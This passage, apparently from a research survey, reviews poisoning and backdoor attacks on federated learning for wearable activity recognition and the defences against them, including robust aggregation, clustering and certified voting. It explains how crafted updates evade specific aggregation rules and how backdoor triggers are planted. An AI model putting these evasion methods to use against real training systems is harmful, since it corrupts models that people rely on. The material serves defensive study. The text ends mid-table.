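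Keeping the penalties fixed may also exaggerate the damage. *Regularisation Can Mitigate Poisoning Attacks* (2020) argues that tests overestimate the attacker when they ignore how the poisoned data would change the operator's settings. Retuning $\lambda_2$ might limit how far a few extreme windows could move the weights.

The relationship matrix might help a server detect poisoning. Zhao and colleagues found that the tasks under attack were always strongly correlated, and suggested that a defence could use this. Among wearable users, though, people who move alike would also have strongly correlated models.

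### Clusters confine an attacker but increase its weight

Deep activity models need a different way to link similar users. Presotto, Civitarese and Bettini's *FedCLAR* groups people whose models have similar weights in the last layer, where differences between users show most. After five ordinary rounds, the server forms the groups and trains a separate model for each by FedAvg. Each device then fine-tunes the last two layers on its owner's data. On WISDM, a dataset of 36 people carrying a phone in a trouser pocket, the F-score rose from 0.76 with FedAvg to 0.86 with clustering and 0.89 with both clustering and fine-tuning. On MobiAct, with about 60 people, it rose from 0.89 to 0.94.

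Presotto and colleagues didn't test poisoning, but some of its effects can be predicted from their design. On WISDM, it produced seven clusters and left six people out, so an average cluster had four or five members. A malicious client with an average amount of data would have about 3% of the weight in a model shared by all 36 people, but 20% in a cluster of five. Its updates would no longer reach other clusters, but for the other four people in its own cluster, the malicious share of the weight would be the same as for Cao and colleagues' users with six attackers out of thirty.

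A careless attacker might not get into a cluster, because training on wrong labels changes the last layer and makes its model look unusual. The attacker would still influence the global model, which FedCLAR trains on everyone's updates and gives to new users and people outside the clusters. A more careful attacker could behave honestly until the server has formed the clusters, since FedCLAR doesn't regroup users within a training session. Clustering also conflicts with secure aggregation, as most robust aggregation rules do.

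Fine-tuning on clean data can repair some of the damage, but only for activities the user has recorded and labelled. Most people have no labelled recordings of falls. Presotto and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes plenty of labelled data on every device, which is unrealistic.

*Hierarchical Clustering-based Personalized Federated Learning for Robust and Fair Human Activity Recognition* (Li, Wang and An, 2023) presents FedCHAR, a system that uses clustering to find malicious clients as well as similar users. Across seven datasets, FedCHAR outperformed five other methods on accuracy, fairness and robustness to attack. This is the most direct evidence that clustering can protect activity models. However, an attacker whose updates resemble those of its neighbours would be harder to separate.

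In *FedCAP*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) replaced fixed clusters with a different mixture of client models for each user, giving more weight to clients with similar updates. This is meant to give malicious clients mostly each other's models, so that their own models deteriorate until the server detects their abnormally large updates. The researchers also warn that strong attackers can disguise themselves as honest clients. If the disguise made an attacker's updates more similar to a victim's, the attacker would gain weight in that victim's model.

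### Recent attacks on personalised training

Another common design, Ditto, trains a personal model on each device and penalises its distance from a shared one. The one-parameter formula applies here too, with $u$ as the shared model's value. A weak penalty keeps out both poison and useful knowledge from other people. *Fine-Tuning Personalization in Federated Learning to Mitigate Adversarial Clients* (2024) cites theoretical work showing that the error that malicious clients cause grows with the differences between users' data, until collaboration is no longer worthwhile. For a wearer with an unusual gait and plenty of labelled data, training alone may then be better.

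*Fusion of Global and Local Knowledge for Personalized Federated Learning* (2023) points out that poisoning can spread through any part of the model that users share. In some systems, a single network on the server generates everyone's personal model. *How to Backdoor HyperNetwork in Personalized Federated Learning?* describes an attack on these systems that transfers a backdoor from compromised clients to all the legitimate users' models.

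Researchers disagree about how well personalisation protects against backdoors. *You can Backdoor Personalized Federated Learning* (2023) disputes a finding by Qin and colleagues that keeping part of each model private makes it much more robust. *Lurking in the shadows* (2024) found that personalisation weakens backdoors, except one designed to fit closely with the model's normal task. In *Bad-PFL* (2025), Fan, Hu and colleagues similarly found that existing attacks with hand-made triggers failed against personalised models, while their own attack succeeded on three benchmark datasets, even with defences in place.

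Some models keep adapting to each user after release, without labels. *FedPoisonTTP* (2025) describes a poisoning attack on this adaptation that caused lasting damage to many honest clients and was hard for basic defences to detect. A watch that adjusts to its wearer's gait could be vulnerable to a similar attack, and the attacker wouldn't need to falsify any labels. None of these recent attacks appears to have been tried on wearable data, and AT2FL seems to have no published test against a clustered or deep activity model.

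## How a server combines updates it cannot trust

The server can protect the shared model by replacing FedAvg's mean with a robust aggregation rule, which limits how far a minority of clients can move the result. Changing the weights of the mean isn't enough. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017) that a single malicious client can set any weighted average to whatever value it wants if it has some weight and knows the other updates. For example, if four clients' values for a parameter add up to 16, a fifth client can make the average of all five −100 by sending −516.

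### Three rules and one example

Suppose five clients train a model with two parameters. A, B, C and D are honest, but D walks with a stick, so D's update differs from the others. E is malicious and sends a large update in the opposite direction.

| Client | First parameter | Second parameter | Krum score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2 | 7 |
| B | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| D (honest, unusual) | 1 | 6 | 50 |
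| E (malicious) | −16 | −8 | 985 |

The four honest updates have a mean of (4, 3.5). With E included, the mean is (0, 1.2), so one client has cancelled all progress on the first parameter and about two thirds on the second.

Blanchard and colleagues proposed a rule called Krum, which uses one client's update and discards the rest. Let $m$ be the number of clients in the round and $f$ the number of malicious clients the operator wants to withstand. For each client $i$, the server finds the $m - f - 2$ updates closest to $\Delta_i$ and adds up their squared distances:

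$$\text{score}(i) = \sum_{j \in N_i} \|\Delta_i - \Delta_j\|^2,$$

where $N_i$ is the set of those closest clients. The update with the lowest score becomes the new change to the model. With $m = 5$ and $f = 1$, each client has two neighbours. B has the lowest score, so the model moves by (5, 3).

Krum ignores distant updates because two attackers could otherwise cooperate to control which update the server chooses. One would send a huge update that moves the mean of all the updates far away, and the other would send that mean. The mean has the smallest total squared distance to all the updates, so the server would choose the second attacker's update.

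Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analysed two rules that treat each parameter separately. The coordinate-wise trimmed mean sorts the clients' values for a parameter, drops the $k$ largest and the $k$ smallest, and averages the others:

$$\frac{1}{m-2k}\sum_{j=k+1}^{m-k} \Delta_{(j)}, \qquad \Delta_{(1)} \le \Delta_{(2)} \le \dots \le \Delta_{(m)}.$$

With $k = 1$, the server drops −16 and 6 for the first parameter and averages 1, 4 and 5. Doing the same for the second parameter gives a combined update of (3.33, 2.67). The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value for each parameter, which gives (4, 3), an update that no client sent.

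All three results are close to the honest mean. In these forms the rules also ignore how many examples each client reports.

### How many attackers each rule allows

Krum requires the server to set $f$, the number of malicious clients, in advance. Its guarantee holds only if $2f + 2 < m$, where $m$ is the total number of clients, so tolerating one attacker takes at least five clients, and 30 clients can tolerate at most 13 attackers. The trimmed mean drops the $k$ highest and $k$ lowest values, and $k$ must be at least the number of malicious clients but less than half of all clients, so 30 clients can tolerate up to 14 attackers. The median has no such setting and requires only that a majority of clients be honest.

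These limits apply to each round. In Tolpegin and colleagues' setup, with 20% malicious clients and five clients per round, about a quarter of rounds would have too many attackers for Krum with $f = 1$ or a trimmed mean with $k = 1$. The operator also doesn't know the true number of attackers, so it may set $f$ or $k$ too low, which lets attackers through, or too high, which discards more honest values.

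The proofs also assume that honest clients resemble each other. Blanchard and colleagues treat honest updates as independent random draws around the true gradient. With 30 clients and $f = 6$, their formula requires an honest update's typical distance from the true gradient to be less than about one thirteenth of the gradient's length. Larger batches reduce that distance, but the gradient shrinks as training nears its end, so the condition eventually fails even if all the wearers move alike.

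Yin and colleagues assume that every client's $n$ examples come from the same distribution. For a class of well-behaved losses, they show that no method can reduce the error in the parameters below the order of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\left(\alpha + \frac{1}{\sqrt{m}}\right),$$

where $\alpha$ is the malicious share of clients. The trimmed mean achieves this rate, and the median does too if clients have enough data. For 30 clients of whom 20% are malicious, the bracket is 0.2 + 0.18, so the attackers roughly double the error. For 30,000 clients it is 0.2 + 0.006. Recruiting more users therefore doesn't remove the attackers' contribution if their share stays the same, though more data per user reduces it.

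*Fixing by Mixing* (2023) bounds the error of a slight variant of Krum that tolerates any minority of attackers, without assuming that clients are similar. If $f$ of the $m$ clients are attackers, the squared distance between the chosen update and the honest mean is at most $6\left(1 + \frac{f}{m-2f}\right)$ times the average squared distance of honest updates from that mean. With 20% attackers, the factor is 8. The bound is loose when wearers differ a lot, because the honest updates are then far from their own mean.

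### Cost and benefit on activity data

Cao and colleagues tested all three rules in the UCI HAR experiment in which six of thirty volunteers flipped their labels. The table shows the share of test windows each model misclassified.

| Rule | No attack | Label flipping |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| Krum | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Median | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The trimmed mean and the median prevented nearly all the damage. When there was no attack, they raised the error by one or two percentage points, while Krum quadrupled it. Cao and colleagues attribute the added error of such rules to the updates they leave out, and Krum leaves out the most. In each round it used one person's batch of 32 windows and discarded the other 29 people's. Krum's error was slightly lower with the attack than without, probably because of which clients it happened to choose.

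Whether a rule is worth using depends on how likely an attack is. If this label-flipping attack is the only threat, the trimmed mean gives a lower expected error than FedAvg once the chance of an attack exceeds about 8%. The threshold is about 14% for the median and 56% for Krum. These percentages are rough because the published errors are reported to only two decimal places.

The test also favoured the defences. Cao and colleagues gave Krum and the trimmed mean the exact number of attackers, and all thirty clients took part in every round. The attackers flipped labels without trying to evade the rules. Attackers who compute their updates to defeat a particular rule do much more harm.

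### Honest users whom the rules discard

In the five-client example, D is honest, but Krum gives it a score of 50 and ignores its update. The trimmed mean and the median both ignore D's value of 6 for the second parameter. D could send 600 instead and none of the three results would change. This property protects the model from E, and the rules can't make an exception for D because their only input is the numbers in the updates.

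Updates from a person who walks with a stick would differ from other users' updates in the same way every round. Krum would rarely choose that person's update, and a trimmed mean would drop its values for the parameters on which it differs most, the ones the model would have to change to recognise the person's gait. With $k = 6$ and thirty clients, the server drops 12 of the 30 values for every parameter, even if every client is honest. Blanchard and colleagues count biases in the distribution of data as a possible cause of Byzantine failures, so their definition can cover an honest client with unusual data.

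As with a targeted attack, the average error would barely show the harm. If 3% of users walk with a stick and the model's error for them rises from 5% to 40%, the overall error rises by about one percentage point, no more than the increase that the trimmed mean caused on UCI HAR.

Rare activities are vulnerable for the same reason. Suppose only one of five honest people has recorded falls. For one of the weights used to recognise falls, that person's update is +10. The other four send −1, because training on windows without falls makes the model less likely to predict one. The mean is +1.2, so a model trained with FedAvg learns to recognise falls. Krum, the trimmed mean with $k = 1$ and the median all give −1, so a fall detector trained with any of these rules could fail even without an attacker.

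Fang and colleagues measured this kind of effect on handwritten digits, with twenty clients and no attack. They reported the error of the honest client with the worst model, under two ways of dividing the images among the clients.

| Rule | Mostly one digit per client, with some of the others | Only three digits per client |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Krum | 0.10 | 0.46 |
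| Median | 0.14 | 0.56 |

When each client had no examples of seven of the ten digits, the median misclassified more than half the test images, while FedAvg was unaffected. Only a minority of clients had examples of any one digit, and the median follows the majority. The digit experiment measures missing classes, so it supports the argument about falls more directly than the one about unusual gaits.

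### Training without a server

In a system without a server, like the one Fang and colleagues tested, an honest client has a reference that a server lacks, because it knows that its own data are honest. Their method, BALANCE, makes use of this. After local training, client $i$ compares its own model $w_i$ with each neighbour's model $w_j$ and accepts the neighbour's only if

$$\|w_i - w_j\| \le \gamma\, e^{-\kappa t/T}\, \|w_i\|,$$

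where $t$ is the current round and $T$ the total number of rounds. They set $\gamma = 0.3$ and $\kappa = 1$. At first a neighbour's model may therefore differ from the client's own by 30% of the length of its parameter vector, and by the last round only by 11%. The limit tightens because honest models should grow more alike as training proceeds. The client then mixes only the accepted models with its own.

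BALANCE works without an estimate of how many neighbours are malicious, and it doesn't assume that most are honest. In tests on handwritten digits, it withstood every attack tried when half the clients were malicious. However, it requires the honest clients to stay connected to each other if the malicious ones are removed.

The table shows results on UCI HAR with six malicious clients out of thirty, again for the honest client with the worst model. The middle attack uses updates computed to defeat the trimmed mean and the median.

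| Rule | No attack | Label flipping | Attack on trimmed mean and median | Backdoor: error | Backdoor: success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.38 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Krum | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Median | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| FLTrust | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.31 | 0.04 | 0.47 |
| BALANCE | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

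BALANCE's error never exceeded 0.05, even under an attack designed specifically against it. Under the attack on the trimmed mean and the median, the error of both rules reached 0.17, and the errors of three other methods for training without a server reached between 0.12 and 0.32. Krum's error stayed at 0.10 throughout, at least twice as high as BALANCE's.

FLTrust did badly in two columns, with an error of 0.31 and a backdoor that worked on 47% of triggered inputs. Cao and colleagues designed it for a server that holds a small clean dataset. In this version, each client used its own model as the reference and accepted any neighbour whose model pointed in a broadly similar direction. That test is probably too weak for whole models, because clients that start from the same model tend to stay similar in direction even when one is malicious. BALANCE also limits how far a neighbour's model can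 be from the client's own.

BALANCE treats unusual users differently than the server-based rules do. The device of someone with an uncommon gait may reject most neighbours' models and have its own rejected, and would then train nearly alone. Its model would still fit that person's movements but would gain little from other people's data. On the digits, a client that trained alone had an error of 0.29, against 0.10 for one that cooperated. The limit of 30% was loose enough to avoid this isolation in the three-digit test, where BALANCE matched FedAvg's error of 0.10 without an attack and stayed at or below 0.14 under all the attacks. A stricter limit would accept fewer malicious models but reject more honest neighbours.

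Exchanging models directly puts clients' privacy at risk, because any neighbour could try to infer something about their data. Fang and colleagues acknowledge such attacks but do not study them.

### Guarantees from a majority vote

Robust rules bound how far attackers can move the parameters, but a small change in the parameters can still change the label of a particular window. *Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients* (Cao, Jia and Gong, 2021) proposes a method that guarantees the label itself. The server trains many separate models, each on a small random group of clients, and classifies a window by majority vote. A malicious client can corrupt only the models it helped train.

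If each group has $q$ clients and there is one model for every possible group, the share of models with no malicious client is $\binom{m-f}{q}/\binom{m}{q}$. In the worst case, every other model takes a vote from the winning label and gives it to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two votes. The winning label is therefore safe if

$$p_y - p_z > 2 - 2\,\frac{\binom{m-f}{q}}{\binom{m}{q}},$$

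where $p_y$ and $p_z$ are the shares of the vote that the winner and the runner-up receive without an attack. This holds whatever the malicious clients do to their labels, readings or updates.

On UCI HAR, the thirty volunteers form 435 pairs, so the experiment used 435 models. The formula gives the lead that a label needs:

| Malicious clients | Models without a malicious client | Lead needed, in percentage points |
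|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.3% | 13.3 |
| 3 | 80.7% | 38.6 |
| 6 | 63.4% | 73.1 |
| 8 | 53.1% | 93.8 |
| 9 | 48.3% | More than 100 |

Certified accuracy is the share of test windows that the vote classifies correctly and with a large enough lead, so it is a lower limit on accuracy under any attack. It reached zero at nine malicious clients, as the formula requires. A single FedAvg model has a certified accuracy of zero with one malicious client. Without an attack, FedAvg was more accurate than the vote because each voting model learned from only two people. Larger groups would make better models but weaken the guarantee, which would cover up to four malicious clients with groups of four and only one with groups of ten, down from eight.

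The guarantee requires a lot of computation and storage for a watch. Each volunteer helped to train 29 models, and every prediction requires running all 435. At four bytes per parameter, the networks in this experiment would take up about 370 megabytes, compared with less than one megabyte for a single network.

*FLCert* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reduced the computation by also testing groups that don't overlap. The server uses user IDs to assign each client to one group, so $f$ malicious clients can corrupt at most $f$ of the groups' models. On UCI HAR, the paper used 15 groups of about two people, which can guarantee a label against at most seven malicious clients. Fifteen randomly sampled groups couldn't guarantee any label against even one, because so few models give an imprecise estimate of the vote shares. Even a unanimous vote would prove only that the label has at least about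 37% support. With 500 randomly sampled groups, some labels were safe against up to eight malicious clients.

Dividing clients into groups that don't overlap protects against a fixed number of attackers, however many clients there are. With 500 groups, the limit is about 250 malicious clients, which is 25% of a fleet of 1,000 watches but 0.025% of a fleet of a million. An attacker who can register fake accounts cheaply could exceed that limit.

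How the server forms the groups also matters. In *CARVY-FL*, Nakada, Nakamura and colleagues (2026) put dissimilar clients together. Their server clusters clients by their first updates, then builds each group from one member of every cluster. They tested this on images, with 100 clients who each had only two of the ten classes. On handwritten digits with 50 images per client, certified accuracy stayed above 80% with up to five malicious clients, compared with up to two when groups were random. Grouping similar clients gave an accuracy of only 26.7% even without an attack, because no model learned to tell one group's digits from another's. Grouping wearers by gait would therefore be a poor basis for a vote if the groups also did different activities. Nakada and colleagues acknowledge that their method creates a new weakness, because an attacker can manipulate its first update to influence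 which cluster it joins.

Mixing the groups helps only if enough users have the unusual data for most groups to include one of them. If one person in thirty has recorded falls, that person contributes to 29 of the 435 possible pairs, and the other 406 models, trained without any falls, will outvote those 29. The guarantee also limits honest clients. If no three clients can change a label, three people who walk with a stick can't correct it when it is wrong.

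## Manipulated model updates and hidden triggers

A malicious client can do much more damage by altering its model update directly than by flipping labels, because a client that flips labels still trains normally, which limits the updates it can produce. *Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?* (2025) reports that, in a test on UCI HAR with six malicious volunteers out of thirty, label flipping raised FedAvg's error from 0.05 to 0.12, while the most damaging manipulated updates raised it to 0.38.

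### What normal training rules out

Most of the experiments on UCI HAR train a logistic regression model, in which one window changes the weights for activity $c$ in proportion to $(p_c - y_c)\,x$. Whatever the label, the gradient for one window can't be longer than $\sqrt{2}$ (about 1.4) times the length of the window's feature vector. A client that flips labels in a batch of 32 windows can only choose one of six labels for each window, and training computes the update from those labels. If the client writes its own update instead, it can set all 3,372 numbers in it (561 weights and one constant for each of six activities) to anything.

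Normal training also makes the changes from a window's gradient add up to 0 across the six activities' weights, because the six probabilities add up to 1 and so do the six values of $y_c$. A manipulated update doesn't have to meet this constraint.

### Crude forms

Raza and colleagues consider four simple kinds of manipulation in their study of heart-rhythm and activity models:

- In sign flipping, the client trains normally, then reverses the sign of every parameter and enlarges it.
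- In a same-value attack, it sets every parameter to one constant, such as 100.
- In an additive noise attack, it trains normally and adds random noise to the result.
- In gradient ascent, it trains to increase the loss instead of reducing it.

Sign flipping does the most predictable damage. Suppose all honest clients send the update $g$, and a share $s$ of clients reverse theirs and multiply it by $\lambda$. The average is

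$$(1-s)\,g - s\lambda\, g = \bigl(1 - s(1+\lambda)\bigr)\,g.$$

*Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation* (2026) describes a standard test in which five of twenty clients reverse their updates and double them. If every honest client sends the update $g$, the average is $0.25\,g$, so the model would still move in the right direction, at a quarter of the speed. Reversing it would take a multiplier above 3, or above 4 if 20% of clients were malicious. FedAvg does not limit the multiplier, but a large one makes the update easy to filter out. In *Bayesian Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2025), sign flipping by 20% of clients cut FedAvg's accuracy on handwritten digits to 10%, no better than guessing. With Krum, the trimmed mean or the median, accuracy stayed at 99%.

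A same-value attack should do little to a linear activity model. Adding one constant to every activity's weights changes all six scores by the same amount for any window, so the activity with the highest score stays the same. Averaging also shrinks the honest clients' weights, which makes the model less confident. A deep network is more vulnerable because the constant also overwrites its hidden layers.

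Independent random noise partly cancels out over time. After 1,000 rounds, it adds up to only about 32 times the noise of one round, while honest updates that keep pointing the same way add up in full. *Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?* tested a harsher attack in which malicious clients sent only large random numbers. On UCI HAR, FedAvg's error rose only from 0.05 to 0.13, and the trimmed mean's stayed at 0.07. On handwritten digits, using a deep network, the same attack raised FedAvg's error to 0.90.

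A single step of gradient ascent gives the same result as reversing the update without enlarging it. Over several local steps, the attack grows stronger because each step increases the error of the client's model, and larger errors produce larger gradients.

### Attacks computed for a known rule

An attacker who knows how the server combines updates can calculate which malicious updates would do the most harm under that rule. Cao and colleagues use a general formulation that Minghong Fang and others proposed in 2020. In each round, the attackers solve

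$$\max_{\Delta'_1,\dots,\Delta'_f}\ s \cdot (g - g').$$

- $\Delta'_1,\dots,\Delta'_f$ are the updates that the $f$ malicious clients send.
- $g$ is the combined update the server would compute if those clients were honest.
- $g'$ is the combined update it computes from the malicious updates.
- $s$ lists the sign of each entry of $g$, as 1 or −1.

If the model's normal change $g$ is (4, −3) and the attack changes it to (1, −1), the attack scores 3 for the first parameter and 2 for the second, or 5 in total. The attacker tries to push the model as far as possible against its normal direction. Because the score uses only the signs of $g$, a unit of movement counts equally for every parameter, regardless of the size of its normal change.

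The Trim attack, the version for the trimmed mean and the median, works by placing all the malicious values on the same side of the honest ones. Suppose the honest clients' values for one parameter follow a bell curve with a mean of +0.3 and a standard deviation of 1, and six of thirty clients send values below all the honest ones. A trimmed mean with $k = 6$ drops the six malicious values, but also the six highest honest values. The remaining 18 average about −0.12, which is 0.42 below the honest mean, so the parameter moves the wrong way. The median falls by about 0.32, to roughly −0.02, so the parameter barely moves.

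With FedAvg, the shift depends on how extreme the malicious values are. If they are 3.5 standard deviations below the honest mean, the average falls by 0.7, from 0.3 to −0.4. In all three cases, the shift is proportional to the spread among honest clients. Late in training, the honest mean approaches zero but the differences between wearers remain, so the attackers increasingly decide which way the parameters move.

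The Krum attack exploits how Krum scores updates. With thirty clients and $f = 6$, Krum adds up each update's squared distances to its 22 nearest neighbours. If six attackers send nearly identical updates, five of the 22 distances in each attacker's score are close to zero, leaving only 17 substantial ones.

If $V$ is the average squared distance of honest updates from their mean, a typical honest update scores about $22 \times 2V = 44V$. A malicious update at distance $r$ from that mean scores about $17\,(r^2 + V)$, which is lower whenever $r$ is less than about $1.26\sqrt{V}$. On this rough estimate, the server can select a malicious update that lies 26% farther from the honest mean than a typical honest one, and it then discards all other updates for that round.

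Cao and colleagues ran both attacks on UCI HAR, with six malicious clients that had access to every client's data and updates. The table shows the error.

| Rule | No attack | Krum attack | Trim attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| Krum | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.36 |
| Median | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.13 |

An attacker evidently benefits a great deal from knowing the aggregation rule. The Krum attack hardly affected the other three rules, and the Trim attack didn't harm Krum. Keeping the rule secret therefore gives an operator some protection, but perhaps not for long, since there are only a few common rules and an attacker can try each in turn.

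The trimmed mean prevented nearly all the damage from label flipping, but under the Trim attack its error was higher than FedAvg's. On these figures, an operator who expects a well-informed attacker would do better with no defence than with the trimmed mean. The median had the lowest worst-case error, at 0.13, compared with 0.22 for Krum. FedAvg's error reached 0.32 but could go higher, because a single client can shift a plain average by any amount.

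The Krum attack raised Krum's error to between 0.90 and 0.95 on all five image datasets in the study, compared with 0.22 on UCI HAR. UCI HAR was the only dataset tested with a linear model, so a deep activity model might be much more vulnerable than the linear one.

Two later experiments repeated the Trim attack on the same data, also with six malicious clients out of thirty. In *Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?*, the error was 0.38 for FedAvg, 0.26 for the trimmed mean and 0.16 for the median. In Fang and colleagues' system without a server, the errors were 0.38, 0.17 and 0.17, respectively. In all three studies, the attack is severe against FedAvg, and using the median instead cuts the error by roughly half or more. Results for the trimmed mean differ, with errors ranging from 0.17 to 0.36. None of the studies reports how much the results vary between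 runs on this dataset.

### Hiding among honest wearers

An attacker who doesn't know the rule can instead make its updates look ordinary. In the Min-Max attack, the malicious update $\Delta'$ goes as far in a harmful direction as it can while satisfying

$$\max_j \|\Delta' - \Delta_j\| \le \max_{j,k} \|\Delta_j - \Delta_k\|,$$

where $j$ and $k$ run over the honest clients. The malicious update is then no farther from any honest update than the two most different honest clients are from each other. The related Min-Sum attack limits the sum of squared distances instead.

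These attacks work better when wearers differ more from one another. In the earlier example with five clients, the honest updates were (4, 2), (5, 3), (6, 3) and (1, 6), the last from someone who walks with a stick. The largest distance between any two of these updates is 5.8, but it would be 2.2 without the last one. One unusual wearer therefore more than doubles the distance within which a malicious update can pass as honest. If the server tightened that limit, it would exclude this wearer first.

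On UCI HAR, *Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?* found that the Min-Max attack raised the error from 0.05 to 0.14 for FedAvg, from 0.07 to 0.16 for the trimmed mean and from 0.07 to 0.17 for the median. Min-Max did less harm than the Trim attack to FedAvg and the trimmed mean, and about the same harm to the median. The two robust rules, the trimmed mean and the median, gave no protection against Min-Max, since both ended with a higher error than FedAvg.

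The paper's own defense, FoundationFL, still uses the trimmed mean or the median but adds extra updates first. The server picks the client update that differs most from the extreme ones, makes 15 copies of it and combines them with the 30 real updates, which lowers the malicious share from 20% to 13%. With the trimmed mean, the error was 0.05 without an attack, 0.08 under the Trim attack and 0.09 under Min-Max.

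That is a large improvement for a simple change, but the chosen client's update now makes up 16 of the 45 updates, and the server chooses it for being far from the extremes. The experiment reports only average error, which could hide an increase in error for people who move unusually.

### Compromised clients that don't communicate

The attacks above assume that malicious clients share information in every round. Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026), in *XFED*, argue that this is unrealistic for a large fleet because devices join and leave unpredictably, messages between them could alert a firewall, and a central controller is a single point of failure. They tested an attack in which each compromised client uses only its own data and the shared models it receives from the server. The client doesn't know the server's aggregation rule or any other client's update.

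Each malicious client computes a normal update, then shifts it in the opposite direction, keeping the shift small enough that the result still looks ordinary. Honest updates point in roughly the same direction, so their opposites do too, and the malicious clients all push the model the same way. They are coordinated in advance, since they all run the same malicious software, but they exchange no messages during training that a defender could detect.

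The next table gives results on UCI HAR for the stronger of the attack's two versions, with a logistic regression model and six malicious clients out of thirty. The last three columns show how many percentage points of accuracy the model lost under each attack. MPAF is an older attack in which fake clients pull the shared model towards a deliberately bad one.

| Rule or defence | Accuracy without attack | XFED | Min-Max | MPAF |
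|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 97.0% | 60.1 | 34.1 | 90.2 |
| Median | 94.3% | 12.2 | 8.2 | 10.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 96.8% | 15.5 | 11.5 | 10.2 |
| Multi-Krum | 96.5% | 10.5 | 5.2 | 0.4 |
| SignGuard | 97.2% | 44.4 | 42.4 | 2.1 |
| FLAME | 94.9% | 56.2 | 55.0 | −0.3 |
| FoolsGold | 97.2% | 6.8 | 4.1 | 3.3 |
| FLTrust | 96.1% | 1.8 | 3.3 | 8.5 |

XFED reduced FedAvg's accuracy to about 37%. It did almost as much damage to FLAME, a defence that discards updates unusually far from the shared model, and to SignGuard, which groups updates by their pattern of positive and negative entries and keeps the largest group. Both defences average the updates from clients that look honest, so a malicious update that passes the filter has its full effect, as it would under FedAvg. The median and the trimmed mean limit the influence of every value they receive instead of filtering clients, and their accuracy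 fell by between 12 and 16 points.

The same two filters stopped MPAF almost completely, although MPAF reduced FedAvg's accuracy to 7%, well below random guessing. A defence tested only against conspicuous attacks can therefore look nearly perfect and still fail against a less conspicuous one.

FLTrust, which compares clients' updates with one computed from clean data on the server, lost less than two points under the XFED attack. FoolsGold lost 36 points on handwritten digits, and Mouri and colleagues call it unreliable, even though its method suits an attack whose clients all push the model in the same direction. It gives less weight to clients whose updates are too similar.

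The comparison with older attacks is less reliable than XFED's own results. Mouri and colleagues found that the Trim attack lowered FedAvg's performance on UCI HAR by only 7 points, whereas the three experiments described earlier found losses of 29 to 34. Their attackers saw only the updates of the six compromised clients, while those of Cao and colleagues saw everyone's, which may explain some of the gap. But it can't explain why Min-Max did much more harm in Mouri and colleagues' test (34 points) than in *Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?* (9 points). In their results table, many figures for the older attacks are also identical to the last digit for two different networks, which suggests a copying error, though the HAR results don't have this problem.

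Even so, an attack that needs so little knowledge and defeats several published defences is a more practical concern than one that needs access to every client's data. The attacker must still control a fifth of all clients to reach these figures.

### How a backdoor stays hidden

The attacks described so far cause errors that users would notice, but a model with a backdoor works normally until its input contains a trigger. *Hammer and Anvil* (2025) describes an attacker who wants both a high attack success rate on triggered inputs and normal accuracy on all others. It also distinguishes artificial triggers, which the attacker adds to the input, from semantic triggers, which already occur in some data. For a wearable, an artificial trigger might be a small pattern that software adds to the accelerometer signal, and a semantic trigger might be a way of walking that only some people have.

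Cao and colleagues used an artificial trigger on UCI HAR. They set every 20th feature of a window to zero, which changes 28 of the 561 features, and chose "walking upstairs" as the attacker's target label. Each malicious client copied some of its windows, added the trigger to the copies, relabelled them and trained on them together with its clean data.

Even a linear model can learn such a trigger. Suppose the model adds a constant of 5 to the score for "walking upstairs", and in ordinary windows the 28 features together subtract about 5. The two cancel out, and the model behaves normally. When the trigger sets the 28 features to zero, nothing cancels the constant, and the model predicts "walking upstairs". This works as long as the features are reliably nonzero in ordinary windows.

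A backdoor is like a class that few people have recorded, but more extreme, because no honest wearer has windows containing the trigger and the attackers supply every example of it. Honest training counteracts the backdoor only indirectly, to the extent that the trigger relies on weights the model also needs for ordinary windows.

A standard accuracy test can't reveal the backdoor because the test windows don't contain the trigger. In this experiment, the error under FedAvg was 0.04, compared with 0.03 without an attack, but 81% of triggered windows received the attacker's label. Training on the extra copies can also improve normal accuracy. Cao and colleagues saw the error fall in some of their image tests and suspected that the copies made the training data more varied. A test for the backdoor would require windows that contain the trigger, which only the attacker knows.

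### Why attackers scale the update

Training on triggered copies is only data poisoning, and averaging dilutes it. In the scaling attack, a malicious client therefore multiplies its update by a large factor before sending it. If $\Delta_b$ is the change that would turn the shared model $w$ into the attacker's backdoored model, and the other 29 of thirty clients send updates close to zero because training has nearly finished, a factor of 30 gives

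$$w + \tfrac{1}{30}\,(30\,\Delta_b) = w + \Delta_b.$$

A single malicious client has replaced the shared model with its own. Cao and colleagues had all six malicious clients multiply their updates by 30, which moved the shared model about six times as far as replacing it required. The linear activity model withstood this. On clothing images and colour photographs, each with ten classes, FedAvg's error rose to 0.90 and the attack success rate was 1.00. A model that gives every image the attacker's label would produce the same figures without any trigger, so the attack had ruined the model without planting a useful backdoor.

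The same probably happened in Fang and colleagues' test of FedAvg without a server on the UCI HAR dataset. The backdoor succeeded every time, but a success rate means little unless the error on normal data is also low. Here that error was 0.82, about what a model would score if it labelled every window "walking upstairs".

The scaling attack on UCI HAR gave the following results in the original 2020 experiment by Cao and colleagues and in the 2025 test of FoundationFL:

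| Rule | 2020: error | 2020: success rate | 2025: error | 2025: success rate |
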